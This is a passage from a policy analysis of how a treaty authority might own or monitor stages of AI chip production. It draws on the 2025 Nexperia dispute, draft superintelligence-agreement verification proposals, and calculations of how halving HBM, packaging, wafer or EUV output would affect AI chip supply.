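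Memory will gradually stop being Huawei's main limit. Epoch estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Chinese makers supply to Huawei, and that by 2028 this will fall to 11 times. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory will grow from nearly 3 times to 9, because TSMC can make much denser logic than SMIC. Huawei could pair more logic with each gigabyte, but it would then need more wafers from SMIC. An authority that owned the three memory makers would therefore have the most control over Chinese AI chips in the next year or two, probably before it could finish negotiating the purchase.

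## Nexperia in 2025: control of wafer plants without control of packaging

An authority that owned one stage of AI chip production would depend on the governments that host the later ones. The Dutch government faced a similar dependence in autumn 2025, when it took powers over Nexperia, a chipmaker with its headquarters in the Netherlands and its largest packaging plant in China. China blocked exports from that plant four days later, and within four weeks a car factory in Mexico had stopped.

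### How Nexperia made its chips

Nexperia makes more than 110 billion transistors, diodes and other simple parts a year for cars and consumer electronics. It grew out of the semiconductor division of Philips. Wingtech, a Chinese company, bought it between 2018 and 2020 for more than 30 billion yuan, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs*.

*Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025), a letter to parliament from the Dutch Minister of Economic Affairs, Vincent Karremans, describes Nexperia's production in two stages. The company made most of its wafers in Germany and the United Kingdom, then shipped them to China, Malaysia and the Philippines, where workers cut them into chips, which they packaged and tested. Karremans wrote that neither stage could exist without the other.

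About 70 percent of the chips Nexperia made in Europe went to China for packaging, according to a Reuters report in Malay Mail, *Nexperia suspends wafer shipments, citing lack of payment* (2025). Most of this work took place in Dongguan, in Guangdong province. The head of Nexperia's Chinese unit puts Dongguan's share of the company's shipments at about 70 percent. According to S&P Global, Wingtech's chairman said that 80 percent of finished-product capacity was in mainland China and 70 percent of that was in Dongguan, or 56 percent of the total. By either measure, more than half of Nexperia's finished chips depended on one site.

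### The order and the court's measures

The American government put Wingtech on its list of restricted companies in December 2024. In June 2025 American officials warned the Netherlands that Nexperia might lose access to the American market if its chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, stayed in his post, according to Dutch News' *US officials had warned about “problematic” Nexperia in June* (2025). Zhang also controlled Wingtech. On 29 September the United States extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on the list, and this covered Nexperia.

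The next day Karremans invoked the Goods Availability Act, which no Dutch minister had used since 1952. He denied that American pressure was the reason. He said Zhang was moving equipment, money and technology from Nexperia to a foreign company that Zhang controlled, and that there were plans to close or shrink the European sites once enough had moved. The order let Karremans block or reverse company decisions that could harm Nexperia or Europe's supply of chips, according to the Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025). For a year, Nexperia could not relocate parts of the company or dismiss executives without his permission. Karremans insisted this was supervision and not a takeover.

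On 1 October some of Nexperia's directors went to the Enterprise Chamber, the division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that hears disputes about how companies are run. It took its first measures the same day, according to the law firm CMS, and ruled on 7 October after an emergency hearing. It suspended Zhang, appointed a director with a deciding vote and placed all but one of Nexperia's shares under an administrator. According to the court's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*, Wingtech's holding company still owned the shares but had lost its majority of the votes. Wingtech had therefore lost control of Nexperia's head office within a week.

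### Four weeks from the order to the first idle car plant

| Date in 2025 | Days after the order | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September | 0 | Karremans issues the order |
| 4 October | 4 | China blocks exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants |
| 9–10 October | 9–10 | Nexperia warns carmakers that it can't guarantee deliveries |
| 26 October | 26 | Nexperia stops sending wafers to Dongguan |
| 28 October | 28 | Honda stops a plant in Mexico |
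| 1 November | 32 | China announces exemptions from the block |
| 19 November | 50 | Karremans suspends the order |

*China Block on Nexperia Chip Shipments Hobble Global Carmakers* reported Honda's stoppage in Mexico. Honda had also halved output at a Canadian plant and planned to close it from 30 October to 6 November, according to Caixin's *China Netherlands Tussle Over Nexperia Threatens Global Auto Supply Chain* (2025). Nissan cut production of its Rogue SUV. The price of some Nexperia parts rose more than tenfold, from a few Chinese cents to two or three yuan.

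The shortage came quickly because carmakers held small stocks and could not easily buy the parts elsewhere. Julie Boote, an analyst quoted by The Jerusalem Post, had expected them to keep several months' supply after the post-pandemic chip shortage. People familiar with the industry told Bloomberg that switching suppliers might take months (*Carmakers Push to Secure Chips as China Trade Spat Escalates*, 2025).

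The export block on packaged chips was enough by itself to stop production at Honda. Nexperia's decision to stop sending wafers came two days before the stoppage and can't have caused it, because those wafers would still have had to reach China, go through packaging and travel on to a parts maker.

### Why head office could not run Dongguan

Nexperia's Dutch parent company owned the Chinese subsidiaries that ran the plants, so whoever controlled the parent should have been able to appoint the local managers and tell them what to ship. Karremans had designed his order to require exports from every Nexperia plant in the world to continue. But China now required a licence for each delivery to customers abroad, so managers in Dongguan who shipped chips without one would have broken Chinese law.

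The local managers then stopped taking instructions from the Netherlands. According to TrendForce (2025), Nexperia complained that its Chinese companies were ignoring lawful directives from head office and refusing to pay for wafers. The Chinese companies had resumed sales to customers in China, but required distributors to pay in yuan. Nexperia (2026) has since removed five Chinese companies from its accounts because of "the loss of actual control", effective 1 October 2025, the day after the Dutch order.

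The export block began to ease within a month, but head office still had no control over its Chinese plants more than a year later. Even if China had lifted the block completely, the Dutch managers could not have relied on the Dongguan plant. An authority would risk losing control in the same way at any plant whose managers feared the host government more than their employer.

Nexperia's main wafer plants, in Germany and the United Kingdom, kept operating even though the Dutch government had no more police power there than in China. So did its packaging plants in Malaysia and the Philippines, which Karremans said were delivering as usual. He also reported broad support from his European partners. The comparison with Dongguan is imperfect, because the managers there had the backing of Wingtech as well as the Chinese government. But it suggests that an owner can run plants in several countries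 as long as none of the host governments opposes it.

### Wafers without packaging, and packaging without wafers

Nexperia's European plants also had some leverage, because Dongguan needed their wafers. Nexperia said it had stopped deliveries because the local managers had broken the payment terms. The Chinese unit disputed this and told customers it had ample stocks of finished and half-finished chips, according to Caixin's *Nexperia Halts Wafer Supply to Chinese Unit Amid Deepening Spat* (2025). Such stocks gave the packaging side an advantage, because a halt in packaging reached customers within weeks, whereas a halt in wafers would not affect them until Dongguan had used its stocks up. Withholding wafers also cut the European plants off from their main route to finished chips.

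Each side then began replacing the stage it had lost. Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* reports that Nexperia China began looking for other wafers in the last quarter of 2025 and reached early production with Chinese manufacturers in July and August 2026, nine or ten months after the European wafers stopped. Nexperia China may have had a head start, since S&P Global describes a fab in Shanghai that was already important to Nexperia's growth plans. In September, the head of Nexperia China expected the three main product lines to have an entirely Chinese supply chain by the end of the year.

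Outside China, Nexperia is adding packaging capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines and buying more from other manufacturers. Its revenue without the Chinese companies rose from $300 million in the first quarter of 2026 to $356 million in the second. The whole group averaged about $525 million a quarter in 2022, so the part under Dutch control brought in about two thirds of that amount in the second quarter of 2026.

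Karremans wrote in November 2025 that preserving the mutual dependence between Europe and Asia would make chip supplies more secure. Since then, both sides have been working to end that dependence. He could still reasonably say that his order had met its immediate aim, because the wafer plants stayed in Europe and he believed they would otherwise soon have gone. In a debate in the Dutch lower house, a Volt MP said the party understood the need to intervene but had questions about the messy way the minister had done it.

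### Suspension and stalemate

Governments, not the company, restarted exports. On 1 November 2025, according to DW, the United States and China announced an agreement that covered Nexperia's chips, and China's commerce ministry said it would exempt exports that met its criteria. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, after what the Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) describes as constructive meetings with the Chinese authorities. Nexperia still had to tell him about any transfer of equipment or knowledge between its sites. The court's measures remained in force, and in February 2026 the court ordered a full investigation of the company.

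By late 2026 each side was suing the other in its own country. In May Wingtech sued Nexperia in Dongguan for 8 billion yuan and the return of its control over the company. In August the Dongguan court froze about 2.1 billion yuan of assets, along with Nexperia's shares in five Chinese subsidiaries. In the Netherlands, Nexperia is seeking about $2 billion in damages from Wingtech, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026).

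On 11 November the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw two of its Chinese claims and stop obstructing Nexperia's business, or face fines of up to €300 million. Wingtech said it would appeal and that the ruling had no legal effect in China. The Dutch court may be able to collect its fines from property within its reach, such as Wingtech's shares in Nexperia, but it cannot make the Dongguan plant package wafers.

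The court-appointed officials are now looking for investors in Nexperia. According to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026), Wingtech says the officials proposed a "Two Circles" structure, in which Wingtech would keep the Chinese companies and outside investors would control the rest. The officials deny that they are currently trying to divide the company. Such a split would give each side legal control of roughly the plants it already runs.

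### A treaty authority in Nexperia's position

An authority created by treaty would start with the consent of its members, whereas the Dutch government acted against the interests of a Chinese owner and the wishes of the Chinese government. Nexperia's experience is therefore poor evidence of how plants would run among willing members, but much better evidence of what could happen if a country hosting a later stage never joined, or joined and then left.

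The Dutch order also restricted decisions without transferring ownership. The parent company already owned the Chinese subsidiaries, but that ownership did not get chips out of Dongguan. Buying the parent's shares would have given the Dutch state the same ownership of the plant, and China could still have refused the export licences. A purchase might have worked better if Wingtech had sold willingly and told its managers to cooperate.

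Nexperia's products are also far simpler than AI chips, and either stage of the AI chip chain would be harder to replace. Building new advanced packaging lines would probably take a year to a year and a half, and replacing TSMC's logic dies would take much longer. An authority that owned the leading-edge fabs could therefore put more pressure on a hostile packaging country than Nexperia's wafer plants could put on Dongguan. It would still lose the dies already in that country, which could be up to eight weeks' output at current production lags if the country packaged all of them. The country could finish those dies for its own use if it had the memory.

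How much this matters depends on the authority's purpose. If it only wanted to stop AI chip production, it could withhold its own product and wait for stocks to run out, wherever the next stage was located. If it had promised chips to its members, or wanted to decide who received them, it would need the later stages to cooperate, and owning one stage would be of little use if a government outside the arrangement hosted the next.

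An owner of ASML would be the most exposed, because its machines go to fabs in other countries and the dies from those fabs still need packaging. An owner of the packaging plants would be the least exposed, since a finished package needs only a circuit board and a server, which companies in many countries can supply. The owner of a fab falls in between, depending on where its dies go next. TSMC still sends at least some of the dies it makes in Arizona to Taiwan for packaging, so an authority that took over the Arizona fabs under a treaty without Taiwan would depend on a government that had not agreed to help it.

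## Treaty proposals that monitor several stages and own none

Recent proposals for an AI treaty leave chip plants with their present owners and use inspectors to track the chips. In theory, this would give a treaty body most of an owner's control over volume and orders, at a small fraction of the cost of buying the plants. Ownership does not guarantee that control, since Nexperia's Dutch parent could not get chips out of the plant it owned in Dongguan. Inspectors would still have to tell lawful activity from unlawful, as the consultants of 1946 warned, but mostly in data centres, where an authority that owned chip plants would also need inspectors.

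### Article VI of the draft superintelligence agreement

The most detailed of these proposals is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They want governments to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than people until researchers know how to do it safely. The United States and China would form an Executive Council, and a technical body under it would coordinate inspections. Members would ban the largest training runs and move all but small groups of AI chips into declared data centres.

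Under Article VI, the technical body would monitor each AI chip from fabrication until it is installed in a declared data centre, including HBM and logic production, testing, packaging and assembly. Scher's group suggests monitoring key inputs too, such as EUV machines. If inspectors could not track a plant's output, the plant would have to stop making AI chips until they could.

Monitoring several stages lets inspectors compare the counts from one stage with those from another. A fab that under-reported its yield to sell dies secretly would also need unreported HBM and an unreported packaging line. An authority that owned only the fabs would lack the HBM and packaging counts unless it also had inspectors at those stages.

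The draft also includes powers that go well beyond inspection:

- The technical body must approve every transfer of AI chips, though it would normally approve those between members.
- Sales of chipmaking equipment need the agreement of the whole Executive Council, even within one country.
- Members would normally refuse to sell chips or equipment to countries outside the agreement.
- The Council may cap the number of AI chips made each year.

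Under the rule on equipment, ASML could not sell Intel a new EUV machine for making AI chips unless the US and Chinese governments both agreed. Together, they would have as much control over new machines as an owner of ASML, without buying any shares.

Scher's group is stricter about equipment than about chips because a country might build a supply chain as a member and then withdraw. The production cap would also limit how many chips a departing member could take with it. But these rules would do little about countries that already have plants. If South Korea withdrew, it would keep its memory factories, as it probably would even if an international authority owned them.

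Taiwan would find monitoring much easier to accept than a sale of TSMC. It is not a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it already lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect its nuclear facilities under an arrangement with the agency and the United States. Scher's group proposes something similar for chips.

### Whether anyone could build a secret fab

Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory adopt much of this scheme in *How to Catch a GPU*. They would track every new AI chip from fabrication to installation, normally refuse transfers outside the scheme and halt production at any fab that inspectors could not track. They expect these measures to be technically sufficient today. If tracking failed, governments could stop production altogether, because so few fabs, packaging plants, HBM makers and EUV suppliers exist.

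A secret fab would escape these controls. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that for some years a plant for frontier AI chips will be too large and complex to build in secret. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Lisa Thiergart, argues that tracking new chips from the fewer than 20 relevant fabs, along with critical equipment such as EUV machines, could probably prevent secret production for years. Scher and Thiergart warn that this might change if highly capable AI helped someone find another way to make chips.

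The argument is less convincing for chips that are merely good enough. Huawei's expected output for 2026 equals about 880,000 H100s and would take more than 115,000 wafers at SMIC's yields. A secret line making the equivalent of 100,000 H100s a year would need roughly 15,000 wafers, about an eighth of the capacity of what TSMC calls a mini-fab. One or two immersion DUV machines could print them. The line would still be hard to hide because it would also need all the other chipmaking machines, experienced engineers, memory and packaging. The easiest place to hide it might be inside a lawful fab, which inspectors would already be visiting.

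Koopmanschap and Barten accept that secret fabs will become more feasible if dangerous AI comes to need less computing power, but they expect hidden data centres to become a problem first. Satellites can reliably find a data centre with 10,000 H100s, which draws about 10 megawatts and needs a large cooling plant. But a hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container with no noticeable cooling equipment outside.

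Chips that already exist are a more immediate problem than secret fabs. Koopmanschap and Barten count 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, of which researchers have traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect around a million to remain unaccounted for after further work. That is about as many chips as the secret production line described above would make in ten years, though not all of the unaccounted-for chips are as powerful as an H100.

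Smuggling under current export controls shows how easily governments lose track of chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024. A treaty body with China's cooperation should do better. Plan A, a US–China deal that the forecasting group AI Futures Project proposed in July 2026, would trace chips through the customer records of Nvidia, TSMC and others. It estimates that governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. If 20.2 million chips exist, governments would still miss about 300,000. An authority that owned every fab would also have trouble finding existing chips, since it would control only new ones.

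### A ban on new AI chips

If monitoring and smuggling controls proved unworkable, Scher's group would fall back on banning all new AI chips. A ban would leave no new chips to divert, but the world would also lose their harmless uses. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Peter Barnett, Scher and David Abecassis develop the idea into a "Chip Production Moratorium" and argue that rival governments could easily check each other's compliance, for example through satellite images and electricity use.

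Barnett and colleagues also grade how ready various measures are. A measure graded "high" faces no remaining technical obstacles, one graded "medium" would take significant effort to put into practice, and one graded "low" lacks a working prototype or a full definition.

| Measure | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Watching for the construction of new fabs | High |
| Shutting down fabs in a way others can verify | High |
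| Inspecting working fabs | Medium |
| Restricting equipment and materials | Medium |
| Checking that new chips contain the required control hardware | Low |

These judgements are preliminary, but they fit the consultants' view that a forbidden operation is easier to detect than misuse of a lawful one. A satellite can show that a fab is idle, but not whether a working fab is making phone chips or AI chips. The easily verified version of the moratorium would therefore stop phone chips too. If governments banned only AI chips, the fabs would stay open and inspectors would have to go inside, as they would under Article VI.

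Barnett and colleagues suggest that a moratorium could delay dangerous AI by decades, possibly without controls on existing chips. That depends on whether the world already has enough hardware to build it, which was uncertain even when they wrote in July 2025. Nvidia's 2026 output alone is equivalent to about 23 million H100s, so a moratorium now would also need strong controls on existing chips.

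### What counts as an AI chip

Under Article VI, making AI chips would remain lawful as long as every chip went on a register, so an inspector in a chip fab would only have to decide which chips belonged on it. The inspector would not have to judge the operators' intentions, which inspectors of national atomic plants would have had to do.

Verifying how powerful a chip is is easier than verifying what its operator intends, because a laboratory can test the chip. American rules introduced in January 2026 for some chip sales to China already require an outside laboratory to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than reported, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*.

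Any performance threshold gives companies a reason to design chips that fall just below it. Nvidia's H20 complied with American export rules, and the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD 2025), a Washington think tank, describes the H200 as nearly six times as powerful. Yet the Center for AI Safety Action Fund cites an estimate that Chinese customers wanted 1.8 million H20s a year, more than all the AI chips Huawei expects to make in 2026. Inspectors could look for HBM instead, but they would then miss the 950PR, which makes up half of Huawei's output.

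Scher's group acknowledges that no clear line separates AI chips from other chips, so its draft sets the limit for a group of connected chips. Any group with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored data centre. Since 16 H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, five of Nvidia's B300s would exceed the limit, as would 11 of Huawei's 950PRs, even without HBM.

This rule works in a data centre, where inspectors can see how many chips are connected, but an inspector at a fab can't tell whether a die will end up in a large cluster or a single workstation. The draft leaves the exact definitions for production plants to an annex that negotiators would have to write.

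The annex could define AI chips more broadly and much less precisely than a ban could, because monitoring too many chips would do little harm. A company could still sell a graphics processor that inspectors had registered unnecessarily, though it would have more paperwork. If an authority owned the fab and refused to make AI chips, the same mistake would leave the company with no processor to sell.

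Ordinary phones and laptops can stay off the register for now. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would require linking 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers. If production of consumer devices were on course to double, Plan A would consider capping it or redesigning the chips so that they could not train AI.

In the data centre, it is again hard to judge what people are doing with their chips. The draft would let companies run existing AI models but ban large-scale training, and both often use the same chips. Training needs much faster connections between chips than running a model does, so inspectors could require slow ones. If inspectors still could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

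Scher and Thiergart think inspectors would struggle to identify activity from outside measurements, such as power use, if a government was trying to deceive them. They also say most of the verification methods they examine need years of research. Tracking chips at the fab therefore solves much of the 1946 problem, but the harder part remains at data centres.

Owning a production stage would not solve the harder problem of checking how chips are used either. An authority that sold any AI chips would need inspectors in its customers' data centres if it cared how they used the chips. The atomic authority would have avoided much of this inspection by running the most dangerous reactors itself. An AI authority would have to own the data centres to do the same.

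### What ownership would add

The draft already gives a treaty body many of an owner's powers:

| Power | Under the draft agreement | With ownership |
|---|---|---|
| Limit total output | Yes, if the United States and China agree | Yes, within the limits of the treaty |
| Refuse a customer | Yes, through approval of transfers | Yes |
| Decide who gets scarce chips | Only by refusing other buyers | Yes, at the fab or packaging stage |
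| Keep an unprofitable plant open | No | Yes |
| Set the plant's methods and research | Not under Article VI | Yes |

An owner could act faster than a council in which either the United States or China can block a new cap. But both countries would probably want the same veto over a body that owned TSMC. The states that negotiated over atomic energy in 1947 also wanted a treaty to restrict the owner's discretion, so an owner might lose its advantage in speed during negotiations.

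Ownership would add more to an authority's power to decide who gets chips. Under the draft, TSMC would still choose among approved customers, and it would presumably favour those that paid most. An owner could set chips aside for medical research or for poorer members that had been promised a share. Governments could do something similar by buying chips and distributing them, though in a shortage they would have to outbid AI companies.

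The owner of a fab could also refuse to make any chip without hardware that reports its location or lets inspectors switch it off. A treaty could require the same hardware, but inspectors would then have to check that nobody had tampered with it during production. Scher and Thiergart worry that governments might insert secret weaknesses at this stage. An authority's own engineers would be better placed than inspectors to notice them, though China and the United States would each still worry about engineers from the other country.

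The best reason for ownership is probably that running a plant teaches the owner how it works. The consultants of 1946 expected inspectors to fall behind the people they inspected, and chip processes change faster than most. Resident inspectors would help. The American nuclear regulator keeps two at each commercial power plant, a precedent that Scher's group cites for monitoring data centres. Inspectors who spent years in one fab could learn which yields were plausible, but they would probably always know less than its engineers because they would not have to solve its problems themselves.

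### What ownership would cost

Plan A's verification hardware would initially cost less than $10 billion and add between 0.1 and 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan. These estimates come from the plan's supporters and don't cover inspectors in fabs. But even at ten times the estimate, the initial cost would be less than a tenth of the $1.1 trillion estimated above for TSMC.

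Astral Codex Ten compares Plan A's chip rules to American controls on addictive medicines, under which factories register with the government and accept inspections. It guesses that the rules would raise chip prices by a few percent. The rules would inconvenience chipmakers, but shareholders would keep their companies and customers would not have to trust a new owner with their designs.

Monitoring would still leave chipmakers with a strong reason to resist the treaty. TSMC's shareholders would lose money under a production cap and could lobby against it every year. If an authority bought the company, it would pay them once and they would no longer have a reason to lobby, though Nvidia and other customers would still want more chips.

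Both arrangements depend on governments to act when someone breaks the rules. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that countries able to destroy a violator's data centres might hold back for fear that the violator would destroy theirs in return. An authority that owned a stage of the supply chain could respond without an attack, by refusing to supply new chips. The Executive Council could do the same, since either member could veto a transfer to the other.

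*How to Catch a GPU*, by Koopmanschap and Barten, considers only whether monitoring is technically feasible. It does not assess legal, commercial or sovereignty problems, how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, or what would happen after inspectors found a violation. Koopmanschap and Barten also take much of their scheme from the draft agreement, so their confidence in monitoring isn't independent support for it. Scher is an author of the draft, the paper on verification mechanisms and the one on halting AI, so the agreement among these four works is less independent than it might seem.

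### Proposals for international ownership

Nobody appears to have published a detailed plan for an international body to own a stage of chip production. Koopmanschap and Barten list the policies in eight proposals for AI agreements or ways of verifying them. Six of the eight would track chip production, three would inspect fabs and two would cap output, but the list does not include buying chip plants. The draft agreement leaves finished chips in private hands, as long as large groups of them are in monitored data centres.

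Other plans rely on national governments to control their own companies. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) would have countries with advanced chip plants negotiate an agreement and impose its rules on their manufacturers. An international agency would oversee AI training and use. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, whose members would restrict exports of advanced chips to countries that had not met international safeguards. Under Plan A, each country would regulate its own companies and let the others check, without a global regulator.

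Some writers do single out one stage, but they propose regulating it rather than owning it. Gwern, in *Slowing Moore's Law*, argues that governments could delay the computer emulation of human brains by regulating chip fabs worldwide. In 2022 the newsletter Slow Boring suggested regulating AI through ASML. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, also describes strict governance of just one part of the AI supply chain as valuable. Guerreschi, in *As States Charge Towards Superintelligence, we Urgently Need a "Baruch Plan for AI"*, uses the atomic plan as a model for handling the race to superintelligence.

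Few people have written about chip treaties in any detail, so the lack of ownership proposals is only weak evidence against ownership. Scher and Thiergart do give one reason not to bother with it, arguing that inspectors need chips to be in a few known places, whoever owns or uses them. But they are writing about finished chips, and the owner of a production stage could also limit how many chips inspectors had to track.

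## What halving output would do at each stage

How much an authority could limit the supply of new AI chips depends on which stage it owns. Suppose it owned one whole stage worldwide and halved that stage's output. Given the share of each stage's output that went to AI chips in 2025, halving HBM or packaging would have cut AI chip production by more than 40 percent, while halving leading-edge wafers might not have cut it at all.

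### The scarcest input

An AI chip needs logic dies, HBM and packaging, and a surplus of one can't make up for a shortage of another. The scarcest of the three therefore sets output:

AI chips = the smallest of (logic dies ÷ dies per chip), (HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip) and (packaging capacity ÷ capacity per chip)

Suppose each chip needs two logic dies and eight memory stacks, and designers can get 2 million dies, 6 million stacks and enough packaging for 900,000 chips. They have enough dies for 1 million chips but enough stacks for only 750,000, so they make 750,000. Losing a fifth of the dies would not change output, but losing half the stacks would halve it. Cuts at two stages don't multiply, because output depends only on whichever input is scarcest after the cuts.

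Chipmakers try not to build capacity they can't use. Chiam and colleagues write that TSMC plans its packaging capacity around its 3-nanometre wafers, since extra packaging lines would sit idle. A stage that serves only AI chips therefore has little slack to absorb a cut. EUV machines affect output indirectly, through the logic and memory wafers they print.

For simplicity, the calculations assume that AI companies want more chips than they can get and outbid everyone else for whatever the authority still supplies. The calculations also assume that each chip needs the same parts as before the cut, that the four largest designers stand in for all AI chip makers, and that nobody has stockpiles or substitutes.

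### Halving total output at 2025 shares

With volume control, the authority halves the total and lets buyers compete for the rest. If AI's share of a stage is larger than the share of supply that remains, AI chip output falls to:

share of supply that remains ÷ AI's share before the cut

The table uses rounded versions of Epoch AI's estimates for 2025, per 100 units of supply:

| Stage | AI's use before | AI's use after | AI chip output | Other buyers' use |
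|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge logic | 12 | 12 | 100% | Falls from 88 to 38 |
| HBM | 90 | 50 | 56% | Falls from 10 to 0 |
| Packaging | 85 | 50 | 59% | Falls from 15 to 0 |

The authority would have to cut logic wafer output by more than 88 percent before AI companies ran short. Halving it would remove 57 percent of the wafers used for phones, computers and other non-AI products, and leave AI chip output unchanged.

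The effect of halving HBM is probably a little larger than the table shows. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers' share reached 97 percent in the last quarter of 2025, and at that share halving the supply leaves 52 percent of output. If the other 3 percent also went into AI chips, halving HBM would halve AI chip output.

The logic result depends on AI companies outbidding other buyers for wafers. Epoch AI thinks they could have expanded their share this way in 2024 and 2025, and wafer prices support this. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in March 2026 that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs about $50 billion and that its Nvidia Rubin chips take about 55,000 3-nanometre wafers. At $20,000 each, the wafers cost $1.1 billion. If wafer prices rose tenfold, the data centre would cost about 20 percent more. A phone with a one-square-centimetre processor would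 cost over $300 more, which few buyers would pay.

Governments might well step in before phone makers lost most of their wafers. The authority could also halve every customer's supply, which would halve AI output too. But an owner that fixes each customer's share is already using order control.

### As AI takes more of the wafers

The logic result changes as AI's share grows:

| AI's share of wafers | AI chip output after halving | Cut needed before AI output falls |
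|---|---|---|
| 12% (all leading-edge wafers, 2025) | 100% | 88% |
| 30% | 100% | 70% |
| 50% | 100% | 50% |
| 60% (3 nm, 2026) | 83% | 40% |
| 75% | 67% | 25% |
| 86% (3 nm, 2027) | 58% | 14% |

The 2026 and 2027 shares are the SemiAnalysis forecasts quoted earlier. If AI companies' share of a stage's output is 50 percent, they take everything the stage produces after halving, and other buyers get nothing. If their share is higher, AI companies lose some output too. SemiAnalysis expected phones to use 437,000 3-nanometre wafers in 2026, and this simple model has phones losing all of them.

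AI's share of all leading-edge wafers is still well below its share of 3-nanometre wafers. *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026) reports that 3-nanometre wafers brought in 33 percent of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 28 percent for 5 nanometres and 8 percent for 2. If AI bought 60 percent of the 3-nanometre wafers, those would make up about 29 percent of TSMC's leading-edge revenue. AI chips that still use 5 nanometres would add to this, but probably not enough to bring the total to half. So if TSMC could freely convert its other lines to 3 nanometres, halving all leading-edge output in 2026 might not reduce the number of AI chips made. TSMC can convert some lines, but the work takes time and the designs are not interchangeable, so the loss of AI chips in 2026 would be between zero and 17 percent.

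Other evidence also suggests that AI companies are running out of wafers to take from phones. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* quotes Wei telling analysts in January 2026 that cloud companies had arranged their power supply years before and now saw TSMC's silicon as the bottleneck. Patel said that no more capacity could be taken from phones and PCs. That seems too strong, since his own firm forecasts that AI will take another quarter of 3-nanometre output between 2026 and 2027, though he will probably be right by 2028.

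New fabs won't relieve the shortage soon. Patel says they take two to three years to build, and 张 says TSMC's latest addition, another 3-nanometre fab in Tainan, is due to start volume production in the first half of 2028. So by 2027, halving leading-edge wafer production would reduce AI chip output about as much as halving packaging would.

### Halving sales of EUV machines

Halving ASML's sales would not stop a single machine that is already printing. Patel estimated in March 2026 that chipmakers had 250 to 300 EUV machines. The table starts from 275, adds ASML's sales plans, assumes that sales in 2029 stay at the 2028 level, and has the authority halve sales from January 2027:

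| End of year | Planned sales | Machines installed as planned | Machines with sales halved | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 65 | 340 | 340 | None |
| 2027 | 85 | 425 | 383 | 10% |
| 2028 | 110 | 535 | 438 | 18% |
| 2029 | 110 | 645 | 493 | 24% |

The effect on wafers would come later than the table suggests. ASML takes each finished machine apart, ships it by air, and rebuilds and tests it at the customer's site, which Patel says takes many months. The fab then has to qualify the line. Halving ASML's output in January 2027 would probably not reduce wafer output noticeably until 2028.

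Even then, AI companies could make up for the loss by taking capacity from other buyers. Patel calculates that a gigawatt of Rubin chips needs about 2 million EUV exposures, including those for memory, or three and a half machines working for a year. He assumes 75 wafers an hour, a third of the rated speed. TrendForce's *TSMC 3nm Monthly Capacity May Hit 180K Wafers by 2026* (2026) reports that TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity was 120,000 to 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and should reach 180,000 by the end of 2026. If AI takes 60 percent of the year's wafers, it gets enough for about 20 gigawatts. Making those chips would occupy about 70 machines, a quarter of those installed at the start of the year. AI chips made on older processes would occupy some more.

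Halving ASML's sales of EUV machines would mainly limit later growth. By the end of 2028 there would be 97 fewer machines, which could have printed about 28 gigawatts of AI chips a year, more than the 3-nanometre wafers of 2026 would provide. Patel expects ASML's output to become the main limit on AI chip production by 2028 or 2029. But even if every EUV machine in the world were used for AI chips by the end of 2028, capacity would be only 18 percent lower than planned, a much smaller loss than halving HBM output would cause.

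Customers could also recover some of the lost capacity by upgrading their machines. ASML says in its *Q3 FY2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) that its service and upgrade business will grow by about 50 percent in 2026, largely because upgrades add capacity quickly and without taking up more space. ASML's next model is 13 percent faster than the current one. If extra upgrades made every machine faster by the same percentage, customers would recover more than half of the capacity missing at the end of 2028.

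### Refusing AI orders

With order control, the authority refuses half of the AI orders and serves everyone else as before. AI output then falls by half at any stage, regardless of AI's share of that stage's output. The difference from volume control is largest at the fabs. In 2025, the fabs' owner could have halved AI chip output by refusing orders for 6 of every 100 wafers and offering those wafers to phone makers, who would have had 7 percent more. Volume control would have cut the phone makers' supply by more than half without affecting AI chip output.

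By 2027 the same refusal would free 43% of 3-nanometre wafers. Other buyers would otherwise be getting only 14%, so they could hardly take all the freed wafers. The authority would have to leave many production lines idle or find new customers.

For HBM and packaging, order control adds much less, because nearly all the customers already make AI chips. AI output falls to 50 percent instead of 56 or 59. Order control does let the owner decide which designers lose their supply.

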